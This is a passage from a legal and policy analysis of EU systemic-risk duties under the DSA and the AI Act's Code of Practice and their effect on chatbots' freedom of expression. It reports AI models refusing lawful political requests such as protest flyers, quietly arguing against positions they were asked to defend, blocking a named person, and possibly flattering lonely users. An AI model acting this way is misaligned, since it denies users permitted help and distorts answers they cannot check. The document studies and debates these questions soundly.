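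The letter disputes all of this. Only one of the company frameworks that the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse material, so a code modelled on them would have the same gaps. The AI Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks even if other companies have duties of their own, and its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The signatories could also cite the politicians who negotiated the Act, who had just published their own protest against the draft's narrow reading.

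The Center for Democracy & Technology examined whether the other laws would fill the gap. The DSA's risk duties apply to an AI provider only if it also runs a designated service. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a product's developer to address only risks it can reasonably reduce through its own work, so they may not cover a bias inside a model bought from another company. The group also challenged the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it.

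The drafters had the stronger case on the Act's wording, but the critics were right that there was a gap. No standalone chatbot was a designated service in March 2025, so a company like OpenAI had no DSA duty to assess whether ChatGPT's answers were biased. The August 2026 designation will fill this gap for ChatGPT, but not for chatbots outside the DSA's strictest tier.

The final text of July 2025 is a compromise. It does not restore discrimination to the mandatory list, but signatories must draw on a list of examples when they first look for risks, and the examples include non-discrimination, freedom of expression, democratic processes and false content. They then check whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. A provider can therefore consider false content, conclude that weaker models produce it too, and assess it no further, although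 it must describe to the AI Office how it selected its risks. The chairs kept their narrow reading and, in their statement, urged the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier models.

The final text on manipulation is broader than the third draft. It covers beliefs as well as behaviour, no longer requires a changed decision, and mentions democratic processes, which the European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed. But the note about lawful expression was dropped with the discrimination category and never restored. It had never applied to manipulation, the risk where lawful political speech is most likely to be affected. The chapter now mentions freedom of expression only as one of the things a model might harm.

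### Persuasion in companies' own frameworks

AI companies had safety frameworks before the Code, but they disagreed about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion. Companies revise the frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" for the other three. In tests of how political texts changed people's opinions, the model's texts were no more persuasive overall than those of professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would deal with the danger through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of covert influence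 operations.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. This is a higher bar than the Code's definition, which does not mention severe harm. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the problem too poorly understood for a firm commitment.

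The Code leaves signatories less choice. For manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may use other criteria only for risks outside those four, and only if tiers are unsuitable. A ban on political campaigning in the terms of service does not meet the requirement for manipulation, so a signatory with a framework like OpenAI's of April 2025 would have to add tiers, though it could do so in documents that only the AI Office sees.

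### A message for students, pensioners and Turkish families

Suppose a campaign volunteer in Berlin asks a chatbot for three messages in favour of a rent cap, one each for students, pensioners and families of Turkish origin. The messages are true and lawful. The chatbot is part of a designated service, and its provider has signed the Code.

The AI Act also has a separate list of high-risk AI systems, including some used to influence elections. The list would probably not apply here. The European Partnership for Democracy points out that it covers only systems intended for that purpose, and that intent is hard to prove when a system has many other uses. The two systemic risk procedures are therefore the main ones to consider.

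| Step | What the company does | Could the chatbot's answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: assessment | Considers whether many such messages could harm elections, and whether limits would harm free expression | No |
| DSA: measures | Adds a notice, stops tailoring by ethnicity, or bans campaign use | Yes |
| DSA: audit and publication | Answers the auditor's criticism and publishes its report | Later, if the criticism leads to new measures |
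| Code: identification | Includes manipulation, because it is mandatory | No |
| Code: scenarios | Imagines a party or foreign government producing thousands of tailored messages a day | No |
| Code: testing | Measures how far the messages change people's opinions | No |
| Code: decision | Compares the result with its tiers | No, but this determines whether safeguards are needed |
| Code: safeguards | Trains the model to refuse, filters its output, or limits bulk use | Yes |
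| Code: repeat assessment | Checks whether users can get round the safeguards by rewording a request | Yes, if the company tightens them |
| Code: report | Lists the topics the model should refuse | No |
| Code: monitoring | Looks for misuse and incidents after release | Yes, if it finds a new problem |

The volunteer's request looks like a small part of the scenario, though she is not the person in it. She gets her three messages if the company defines distortion as false claims and hidden senders, but a refusal or a single neutral text if it includes any political message tailored to a group. The broader rule is probably easier to automate, because a filter can detect that a message is for pensioners but can't easily detect whether it distorts their views.

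A limit on bulk use would hinder an automated campaign without changing the volunteer's answer. Both laws allow such a limit, and under the DSA it would be easier to justify as proportionate.

### The two procedures compared

| | DSA | AI Act, following the Code |
|---|---|---|
| When the company assesses risks | Every year, and before features with a critical impact | Before release, after major changes, and through continuous monitoring |
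| Limits on the measures | Reasonable and proportionate, with particular weight on fundamental rights | Appropriate, and in proportion to the risk |
| Test before release | None | The company must judge the risks acceptable |
| Refusal as a measure | Not mentioned | Listed as an example |
| Who sees the results | The Commission and auditors, later the public | The AI Office, and the public only if a summary is necessary |

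## Whose freedom of expression is affected when a model refuses

If a chatbot refuses to write the Berlin volunteer's messages about a rent cap, she loses help with her campaign. The students and pensioners who would have read the messages may lose access to her arguments, and the company has exercised its own freedom to decide what its chatbot writes. "Freedom of expression" can refer to any of these interests, and a rule that serves one may harm another.

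### Four interests in one answer

Someone who asks a chatbot what a party has promised on pensions wants to receive information. Other people have usually published it already, so if the chatbot refuses, the user has to spend some time looking elsewhere, or stays uninformed if she gives up.

The volunteer already has an opinion she wants to express and is looking for better words. This kind of help matters most to people who write with difficulty or in a second language. If the model refuses, she loses a tool but is still free to write the messages herself.

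The company wants to decide what text its product writes. Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and the European Court of Human Rights held in *Autronic v Switzerland* (1990) that companies also have freedom of expression. Governments can pressure a company to make its model answer as well as refuse. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers (Calvert, *Chilling Political Dissent*, 2026).

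Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, because the DSA lists media pluralism among the rights at risk. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

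An answer can harm a publisher as much as a refusal can. In a case now before the EU's Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over Gemini's use of its news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an independent adviser to the court, describes publishers' two complaints: chatbots take their articles without permission or payment, and the summaries may replace the originals. According to Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a Ukrainian newspaper report on the opinion, Szpunar would let a chatbot repeat the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's right if it reproduces the article so recognisably that nobody needs to open the original. The court does not have to follow this advice and was still deliberating in November, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).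 A refusal to summarise an article may therefore protect the publisher but leave the user without the summary.

### Articles 11 and 52 of the Charter

Article 11 of the Charter, the EU's bill of rights, protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information "without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers". It covers the person asking a question and the person drafting a speech. Its second paragraph requires respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media. *Article 11*, a page from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, includes the official explanation that this right has the same meaning as the one in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

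The Charter binds the EU's institutions and, according to the European Commission's *Know your rights*, national authorities when they implement EU law. It does not directly bind private companies such as OpenAI or Google.

Article 52 sets the conditions for limiting a right. According to FRA's *Article 52*, the law must provide for the limit, and the limit must leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises or the need to protect other people's rights. Courts usually ask whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is too heavy for the benefit.

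The explanation to Article 11 also rules out limits on expression that go beyond those in Article 10 of the Convention. The aims permitted by Article 10 include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, and the protection of health and of other people's rights. They do not include "civic discourse", a heading in the DSA, or "society as a whole", a phrase from the AI Act. An authority that restricted lawful answers to protect civic discourse would have to show that the restriction served a permitted aim, such as protecting other people's right to a free election.

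### State-required measures and a company's own choices

Article 52 applies most clearly when an authority specifies the measure, for example by ordering a company to make its chatbot refuse a certain kind of question. The company could also challenge such an order as a limit on its business freedom, though probably with less success. In July 2025, Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on a dispute between Meta and Italy's media regulator over payments to publishers. According to the court's press release, he accepted limits on Meta's business freedom because they served the economic viability of the press.

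The systemic risk duties normally work less directly, because the company chooses which measures to take. But EU lawmakers can be responsible for a restriction that a company carries out. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland challenged a copyright law that made sharing platforms liable for certain uploads unless they did their best to keep them off. Large platforms could hardly comply without automatic filters. The EU's Court of Justice found that the law itself limited users' freedom of expression, but upheld it because it contained enough safeguards, including a ban on blocking lawful uploads and a right to complain.

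A court could reason the same way about refusals. The link between the law and the refusal would be weaker, because the DSA and the AI Act leave companies more choice than the copyright law did. If a company could have added a notice but chose to refuse, the refusal is partly its own decision.

If no law pushes the company towards a refusal, the Charter's test does not apply directly, but Article 14 of the DSA contains a weaker version of it. Intermediaries that restrict information from their users must enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights.

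Some critics want AI companies to go further. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, argues that human rights standards would require clear, public and detailed usage policies, and well-justified restrictions that are no broader than necessary. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) makes a similar case. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, relies on the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. These principles make companies responsible for respecting human rights, but no court can enforce them as law.

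### A manifesto, a warning and a protest speech

Suppose the Commission ordered a designated chatbot to refuse to summarise a far-right manifesto that is lawful to publish. The order might lack a legal basis, because the DSA does not mention refusals and some lawyers doubt that it allows orders against particular lawful views. The order would probably leave the essence of the right to freedom of expression intact, because people could still read the manifesto elsewhere. Preventing crime is a permitted aim for such an order.

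Necessity would be the hardest part to prove, because the chatbot could summarise the text critically and refuse only to write new propaganda or help plan violence. Students and journalists who need to know what the manifesto contains would lose a useful summary, and committed sympathisers would read the original anyway. The order would therefore probably be disproportionate.

If the company refused on its own initiative, it would not have to prove any of this. It could decide that it does not want its product to summarise such texts. The manifesto's author might want more readers, but he has no general right to a summary from someone else's model.

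A warning is easier to justify than a refusal. If a user asks whether a politician's claim about crime and immigration is true, the chatbot can answer, add that researchers dispute the figures, and link to official statistics. The user gets the information, and nobody loses help with their own speech. Calvet-Bademunt prefers such responses, including debunking and counterspeech, to censorship.

If the state requires the warning, the company's interest is most at stake, because it has to publish a message it may disagree with. A duty to link to official statistics interferes less than a duty to use the government's wording. The politician also has an interest, and a chatbot that attached warnings to only one party's claims would treat that party unfairly even if every warning was accurate.

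The third user wants help with a speech for a peaceful protest against the government. Human rights law gives political criticism especially strong protection, so an EU authority would find it very hard to justify requiring the model to refuse. A rule against incitement to violence would restrict less speech and address any real danger more directly.

The Oversight Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems, and on average they refused more than twice as often when the target was a government that punishes criticism. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Claude Opus 4 warned in one refusal that protest material could put people at risk. The warning is reasonable for someone planning to protest under a dictatorship, but the model could have given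 it and still written the flyer.

These refusals do not breach the Charter if the company chose them freely, even though they deprive users of help with highly protected speech. The Board could not determine what caused the refusals, which might be the training data, deliberate restrictions or both.

### Who can demand reasons or appeal

The DSA gives users more rights when a service does more with the content they supply. Some duties apply to all intermediaries. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, have further duties, and online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, have still more.

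ChatGPT is a search engine, which makes it an intermediary but not a hosting service or a platform. The European Commission classified Reddit and Roblox as platforms.

| User's right | Services that must provide it | Does it cover a refusal by ChatGPT's search function? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms, enforced proportionately (Article 14) | All intermediaries | Possibly, if the company enforces its terms against the user's request |
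| A statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, including platforms | No |
| A complaint to the company (Article 20) | Online platforms, except most small firms | No |
| Settlement by an outside body (Article 21) | Online platforms, except most small firms | No |

Article 14 is the only one of the four that clearly applies to search engines, but it covers only restrictions on information that users provide. That includes a question typed into ChatGPT but not the model's answer. Article 14 is therefore easier to apply when a filter blocks a question for breaking the company's published rules than when training has made the model less likely to answer.

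Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the status of ChatGPT's ordinary chat function, as distinct from search, remains unsettled. Because ChatGPT stores conversations and uploaded files, a court might treat part of it as a hosting service. Article 17 would then require the company to give reasons when it suspends the service "in whole or in part" because a user's information is illegal or breaks the terms. That phrase more naturally describes losing access to an account or a feature, though a lawyer could argue that refusing one question also suspends part of the service. On the more natural reading, oddly, a user who lost her account over forbidden questions could demand an explanation, but a user who received a hundred refusals could not.

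The rights to complain and to have an outside body settle the dispute are even harder to claim, because a private conversation does not spread anything to the public. These rights might apply if users could publish their chats through the service and the company took one down.

Even where these procedures apply, they are slow for someone who needs a speech within days. A platform's user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. An outside body normally has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, and its decision does not bind the company. Such a procedure would be more useful against recurring refusals, since one successful complaint could lead the company to change its rule for everyone.

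A user whom ChatGPT refuses has a few other options. All intermediaries must offer a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. A European Parliament summary of the DSA also lists the rights to complain to a national authority and to seek redress when the rules are broken. An authority could examine whether OpenAI enforces its terms proportionately, but the user would still not get the answer she asked for. A publisher whose articles ChatGPT leaves out has no right to a statement of reasons either.

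The Oversight Board wants companies to notify users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer. Companies cannot rely on the model to do this. Some models in the Board's test refused to criticise Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. A company could record which rule made a filter block a question, but would find it much harder to give an honest reason for a refusal that came from training.

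### Does a refusal restrict anyone's expression?

There is a good case that a model's refusal doesn't affect anyone's freedom of expression. Nobody calls it censorship when a speechwriter turns down a client, because the client can hire someone else or write the speech herself. A chatbot's refusal likewise deletes no text and punishes nobody.

European case law supports this view. In *Leander v Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to receive information stops governments from cutting people off from what others are willing to tell them. A company that declines to answer is not willing to share the information. In *Appleby v United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there, and the court found no violation because they could campaign elsewhere. Forcing a company to produce an answer would also interfere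 with its own freedom of expression.

Suzor, who took part in the Oversight Board's study, disagrees in *An Export We Don't Want*. He concludes that models that reflect repressive governments' speech rules end up restricting all users' free expression. This probably goes too far as a legal claim about refusals that companies choose freely.

But the speechwriter comparison does not hold when the state causes the refusal. A speechwriter who turns down a client because the government has threatened to fine her is not exercising her own freedom. A company that would have answered without the threat is a willing speaker in the sense of *Leander*, and the state has kept the user from receiving its answer.

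The comparison also fits drafting better than searching. A search engine passes on what other people have written, so when it leaves out a newspaper or refuses to summarise a manifesto, it may affect both an author who wants to be read and someone who wants to read them. This is a good reason for the DSA to require designated search engines to assess their effect on expression, though it does not make the company a public authority.

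The Oversight Board adds that firms which build products on a model may find it hard to override a restriction trained into it. In *Appleby*, the court left open whether a state would have to step in if private owners made any effective exercise of free expression impossible. People who can choose between several chatbots, use a search engine and write for themselves are far from that situation. They would be closer to it if all the leading models refused the same lawful requests. If companies had trained the models to refuse in order to comply with the same law, it would also be harder to argue that the state was not responsible.

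## The argument that risk duties lead to overcautious answers

Free-expression advocates argue that the systemic risk duties will make chatbots more cautious than they need to be, even if no authority ever orders a refusal. A company that faces vague duties and large fines will play safe, they say. The argument has five premises:

1. The duties reach lawful speech.
2. A harmful answer costs a company more than a lost lawful one.
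3. Outsiders can hardly see the lost answers.
4. Companies respond to the duties by restricting speech.
5. What holds for platforms also holds for AI models.

No single advocate sets it out in quite this form, and much of the reasoning is older than chatbots.

### Censorship through intermediaries

American legal scholars developed the theory for internet providers, search engines and message boards. Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, described how governments that could not reach anonymous or foreign speakers turned to the private companies that carried their speech. Under a "good corporate citizenship program", for example, the FBI asked internet providers to take down constitutionally protected websites. One provider readily took down a video about an imaginary New Year's Eve attack on Times Square.

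Kreimer expected such companies to make mistakes, such as taking a family photo album for child pornography. He also expected them to stop checking, because one more customer earns a provider very little and dropping a risky website is nearly always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. Other scholars welcomed this pressure on providers because it gave states some control over illegal material online.

Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argued that this is worse than the ordinary self-censorship of anyone who might be sued, because the company has less to gain from the speech than the speaker does. A whistleblower badly wants people to know about a fraud, but the operator of the message board earns about the same from advertising whether the post stays up or not, and could be sued over it. The operator therefore deletes accurate reports along with invented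 rumours. Bambauer (2012), in *Orwell's Armchair*, even argued that open censorship by statute is preferable to indirect methods.

The systemic risk duties are looser than the liability these scholars had in mind, because they make a company answerable for assessing and reducing risks badly, not for a particular text. Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Are Risks the New Rights?*, call the DSA's approach "managerial co-regulation" and point out that it replaces rules with open-ended standards. Such standards weaken the link between the law and any one withheld answer, but they also leave the company less sure of what it may safely allow.

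### The duties reach lawful speech, but also protect it

The duties almost certainly cover some lawful speech. The DSA's preamble mentions such speech directly, and the Commission has extended the idea to AI. As Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) point out in *That Violates My Policies*, its 2024 election guidelines recommend that designated services change their terms to "significantly decrease the reach and impact" of AI-generated disinformation and misinformation. The Code of Practice lists "hateful" and "radicalising" content among the things for AI providers to consider. Calvet-Bademunt asks whether a text that promotes a protest or opposes abortion could count as a risk to "society as a whole". FIRE, an American free speech group, fears that companies will remove lawful deepfakes that criticise politicians before anyone complains.

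The Dutch data protection authority has already connected lawful chatbot answers with the AI Act. According to *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, 2025), it believes that chatbots' voting advice may violate the Act and has sent its findings to the Commission. Its view does not bind the Commission. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt object that Europeans regularly read openly partisan newspapers, and ask why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard of neutrality.

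Defenders reply that the DSA also requires companies to assess whether their own restrictions are excessive. A November 2025 report by the Commission and the board of national DSA authorities repeatedly stressed that risk assessments are meant to protect fundamental rights, according to Brussels Signal's *EU ‘disregards censorship concerns’ in review of online policing law* (2025), an article sympathetic to the critics. In a debate summarised in Digital Watch's *Transatlantic rift on Freedom of Expression* (2025), speakers described the DSA as a framework for reducing risk rather than a tool of censorship. They contrasted the American emphasis on the individual's right to speak with a European view of free expression as a way for people to take part in democracy. On the European view, abuse that drives people out of a debate on a platform is also a free speech problem.

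*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* gives the most careful version of this defence. It argues that an appeal can correct only one moderation decision at a time, whereas a risk assessment can address the design of a ranking system that makes thousands of posts hard to find.

Critics doubt that companies will judge proportionality well. Del Campo and colleagues, whom Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite, object that the DSA leaves the proportionality test to companies, which then weigh a restriction against the risk they want to reduce rather than against the law's legitimate aims. A company that starts with an alarming risk will find many restrictions proportionate. The risk reports that platforms have published since 2024 are the obvious place to check whether companies examine their own restrictions as seriously as harmful posts.

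### When refusing is cheaper

A toy calculation shows why the relative cost of mistakes matters so much. Suppose a harmful answer costs the company H, in lawsuits, bad press and trouble with regulators. A wrongly refused answer costs it L, in annoyed users and lost business. If p is the probability that answering would do harm, the expected cost of answering is p × H. Refusing is a mistake only when the answer would have been harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L. Refusing is cheaper when

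p > L / (H + L)

If H is 100 and L is 1, the company saves money by refusing whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If L is 10, the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9%.

Suppose that 50 of the answers to 1,000 similar election questions would do harm. The company cannot tell which ones, so it needs one policy for all 1,000. It could also answer with a notice, such as a link to the official election site. Suppose the notice halves the harm but reduces the benefit of each harmless answer by 0.5 because it irritates people. All these numbers are invented.

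| Policy | Total cost if L = 1 | Total cost if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Answer with a notice | 2,975 | 2,975 |
| Refuse everything | 950 | 9,500 |

When lost answers count for almost nothing, refusing all 1,000 questions scores best, although 950 of the answers would have been harmless. When they count ten times as much, refusing scores worst and the notice scores best.

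This is why it matters that the DSA treats lost speech as a risk. If a company must record needless refusals in its assessment, and an auditor or the Commission can fault it for ignoring them, L includes some of the regulatory trouble that would otherwise count only toward H. Long before the DSA, Tushnet similarly argued in *The George Washington Law Review* that if American law spares internet intermediaries responsibility for users' unlawful speech, it should at least consider deterring them from interfering with lawful speech.

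But the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a law that made both ten times higher would not change it. The advocates therefore have to show that the duties raise the cost of harmful answers by a larger factor than the cost of lost answers. This is fairly plausible for the AI Act, because neither its definition of systemic risk nor Article 55 mentions freedom of expression. For the DSA, it depends on whether the Commission ever pursues a company for restricting too much, which its enforcement record can help to show.

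The calculation also overstates the role of fines. Neither law sets a fine for a single bad answer, and a company with a sound assessment can give many bad answers without being fined. For most questions, H is probably mainly bad publicity, which companies feared before either law existed.

### Do users punish refusals?

The usual objection is that providers already lose business when their chatbots are overcautious, because a user who is lectured or refused an answer can switch to another chatbot within seconds. Some advocates of intermediary liability made the same argument about message boards, expecting lost customers and bad publicity to prevent excessive blocking.

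There are signs of such pressure on AI companies. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared models in 2025 with their results from early 2024 and found that outright refusals had become rare and that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were noticeably more willing to engage with controversial views. These three companies and Meta also described efforts to refuse less or to represent more viewpoints. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who criticize the duties, acknowledge this trend but add that models still block some lawful discussion of abortion, transgender athletes, Taiwan's sovereignty and the effects of colonialism.

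The decline is weak evidence about the effect of the two laws, because the AI Act's duties for model providers had only just begun when the researchers tested the 2025 models, and no standalone chatbot was yet a designated service. Pressure from customers, better training methods or political criticism in the United States may have caused the decline. Evidence that people leave a chatbot because of its refusals is hard to find.

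Wu thought that market pressure could reduce excessive blocking but not eliminate it, because users often lack a real choice or don't know what a company is blocking. A chatbot subscriber who uses the product mostly for work is unlikely to cancel over one evasive answer about immigration. Some customers also don't want more openness. Kreimer cites Yahoo, which closed its user-created chat rooms in 2005 after major advertisers withdrew over sexual content involving children. A bank or school that builds a service on an AI model may likewise prefer one that avoids politics altogether, and it pays far more than a single subscriber.

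### Who notices a lost answer

Kreimer worried that with private censorship, often neither the speaker nor the audience knows that a message was lost, and nobody reviews the decision. Keller, a specialist in platform law, similarly argues that for every needless online deletion that came to light, others may have gone unnoticed. If the public can't see a loss, it can't complain about it, and L stays low.

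A missing argument or an added doubt is much harder for the person asking to notice than a chatbot's refusal, because the answer looks complete.

However, outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a platform's moderation, which they would have to test by posting controversial material in public and seeing what stays up. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts, 512 in all. They counted refusals and also found modest evidence of a softer restriction, in which a model gave arguments against the position it was asked to defend. Most models also wrote abstract arguments for a view, which a student might need for an essay, more readily than a social media post expressing it, which the Berlin volunteer might need for her campaign.

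So the premise is too strong if it means that nobody can detect lost answers, but it is stronger as a claim about causes. None of the eight companies disclosed its training data or the later stage of training in which it rewards some answers over others, and outside testers cannot distinguish a legal department's instruction from a side effect of training. The Oversight Board had the same difficulty with its protest flyers. Researchers can come closer to identifying the cause by comparing a model's answers with and without a known safety measure. Auditors could come closer still if they looked at the right documents.

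### Restricting, informing or redesigning

Calvet-Bademunt considers it reasonable, from a company's point of view, to put other interests before free expression if this avoids fines and damage to its reputation. *The Bleak Future of Human Rights Impact Assessments in the Technology Sector*, published by CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, explains why doing more than the law requires is more harmful with speech rules than in other areas of law. It takes lawful speech away from the public, whereas going beyond data protection law may cost the company a bit of extra money.

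An episode at OpenAI shows how crude a response to legal pressure can be. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue for defamation after ChatGPT made false statements about him. Users later noticed the chatbot abruptly ended conversations when his name came up. Experts cited by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to block certain names, which would have suppressed true statements about him as well as false ones. But a lawsuit over one false claim is a much more definite threat than a duty to assess risks to society.

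Chinese law is a more extreme case. Alibaba's model systematically refused the researchers' prompts, and the researchers link these refusals to strict state control of AI-generated content. The example shows that law can make a model refuse, but not that the European duties will, because China requires AI systems to conform to official ideology and neither EU law has a similar requirement.

The main objection is that companies have better ways to reduce a risk than making answers more cautious. They can add information, as the notice does in the toy example, or change how the product works. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT under the DSA, stresses that systemic risks often come from a service's design and business model, for instance when it promotes whatever keeps people engaged. If a chatbot flattered lonely users to prolong their conversations, the company could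 fix this design problem without withholding any opinions or facts.

Language models also differ from the internet providers in Kreimer's theory. A provider often blocked a whole website because it had no practical way to edit one page. A model can write a careful answer about as easily as a refusal, so there is less need to block a whole topic. But rewording an answer is just as easy, and far fewer people will notice it than would notice a refusal.

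A company also won't necessarily choose a milder measure just because one exists. In the toy example, the notice beats a refusal only if L is above about 3. Below that, a company that considers only its own costs will still refuse, even though the notice would serve users better. The platforms' reports are also useful evidence here because they list the measures each company chose. Many labels and design changes would count against the advocates, while frequent removal or demotion of lawful posts would support them.

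### From platforms to models

Calvet-Bademunt and Barata worry about broad terms and a political enforcer in both the DSA and the AI Act, though they accept that the two laws' definitions of systemic risk are not identical.

The differences are large enough to make this the weakest premise for most models. Of the Code's four mandatory risks, only harmful manipulation has much to do with public debate. Refusing to help with nerve gas, for example, does not restrict political argument. Even biasing a user's text is unlikely to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026).

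Some civil-society groups have the opposite complaint to the free-expression advocates. The European Partnership for Democracy finds the Code's language on democracy too abstract to act on and wants it to name specific threats to elections, such as vote suppression. More detail could protect speech if it confined companies' attention to clear abuses, but a long list could restrict it. Much depends on how companies interpret harmful manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where companies were still discussing with the Commission how to identify scenarios for it.

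The theory of indirect censorship may not fit AI companies either. Wu said it does not apply when the company is really the original speaker, and a chatbot's text comes from the company's own model. Wu also excluded duties that lawmakers wrote specifically for intermediaries, since lawmakers can then take the companies' incentives into account. The DSA's risk duties are an example of such duties.

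But Wu was writing about websites in 2011, and his reasoning partly favours the advocates. He identified the original speaker by its incentives, and criticised courts for asking only who had come up with the words. A newspaper columnist has her reputation and convictions at stake in an article, whereas an AI company produces millions of answers a day and has almost no stake in any one of them. It may therefore give up a controversial answer as readily as a message board gives up a stranger's post. A duty written for intermediaries can still be badly balanced, however.

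The comparison between the two laws will soon matter less for ChatGPT, because the DSA's duties will apply to it directly. It is still uncertain whether a company treats its model's answers the way platforms treat users' posts. The closest evidence comes from designated services that already have AI features, such as Google's search summaries and the chatbot Grok on X.

### What each side would change

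Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt want the EU to narrow or remove the systemic risk provisions of both laws. They would rely instead on a wide choice of models, including open-source ones that developers can adapt, so that no company or authority decides what a balanced answer is. In the toy calculation, narrower duties would lower H, and more competition would raise L. They also ask what a less liberal government could do with such vague powers, and cite a Turkish court's partial block of Grok in July 2025 over insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values.

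The advocates differ in how hostile they are to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). ADF International, a Christian legal organisation, calls the law censorial in *EU ignores free speech concerns in review of censorial Digital Services Act* (2025) and reports that the Commission denied any threat to free speech. Del Campo and her co-authors, who are less hostile, write in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* (2025) that the DSA could make platforms respect rights more, but that its current form invites misuse for censorship.

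*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* would keep the duties but change who decides what they require. Its author, Niklas Eder, agrees with the critics that the Commission should not define which lawful speech is harmful, because freedom of expression binds it directly. He wants the Commission to run the procedure while civil-society groups develop the standards over time, with companies obliged to respond to them. The effect on chatbots would depend on what those groups complained about, since evidence of needless refusals would discourage companies from refusing, while a record made up mainly of harmful answers would give them another reason to refuse.

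## How platforms have treated speech in their risk reports, 2023 to 2026

The risk reports of designated services are the best record of whether companies treat lost speech as a real harm. Google and the largest social networks all name harm to free expression as a risk, and Google defends leaving some harmful but lawful content available. But companies rarely measure how much lawful speech their safeguards remove.

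The public record has gaps. When the first reports came out in November 2024, some companies released their 2024 assessment and others released only their 2023 assessment. The third round followed in late 2025, and some fourth-round reports were still missing on 1 December 2026. X has also cut many of its figures on removed posts and suspended accounts from the public version.

### How companies rate the risk to expression

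Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) divides the DSA's four groups of risk into 42 "risk statements". An earlier list had 40, according to the Oversight Board's *Reasonable, Proportionate and Effective?* (2025), a review of all the risk reports and audits available by October 2025. Five of the 42 concern expression and media pluralism, including the risk that a service removes content unnecessarily or that users cannot appeal. Three others explicitly cover "non-illegal" content, namely hate speech, harassment and support for terrorism. Google therefore treats both some lawful speech and the unnecessary removal of such speech as risks.

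For each statement, Google estimates how many people the harm could affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is. It gives severity more weight than probability. Google then judges how much risk remains after its existing safety measures. It describes the results in words such as "low" or "elevated" and publishes no scores.

Google found that its search engine posed a low remaining risk to expression but an elevated risk from several kinds of harmful content, and it accepted this. If someone clearly wants to find objectionable material, Google considers showing it "not just tolerable, but the right outcome". Google Maps has a narrower purpose and stricter rules, so its risk to expression is higher and its risk from harmful content is lower.

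Google is also stricter when it presents information itself. It removes ordinary links only in limited circumstances, but before its AI writes a summary above the results, filters check whether the question seeks hate speech, explicit or violent material, or content about private individuals. The rules for these summaries also cover content that contradicts the consensus on topics of public interest. Google says it treats such features differently because users may find their content more credible. In its account of the summaries, it does not report how many harmless questions the filters stop. OpenAI could use the same reasoning in its assessment to justify tighter limits on ChatGPT, which mainly writes answers, than Google sets for links.

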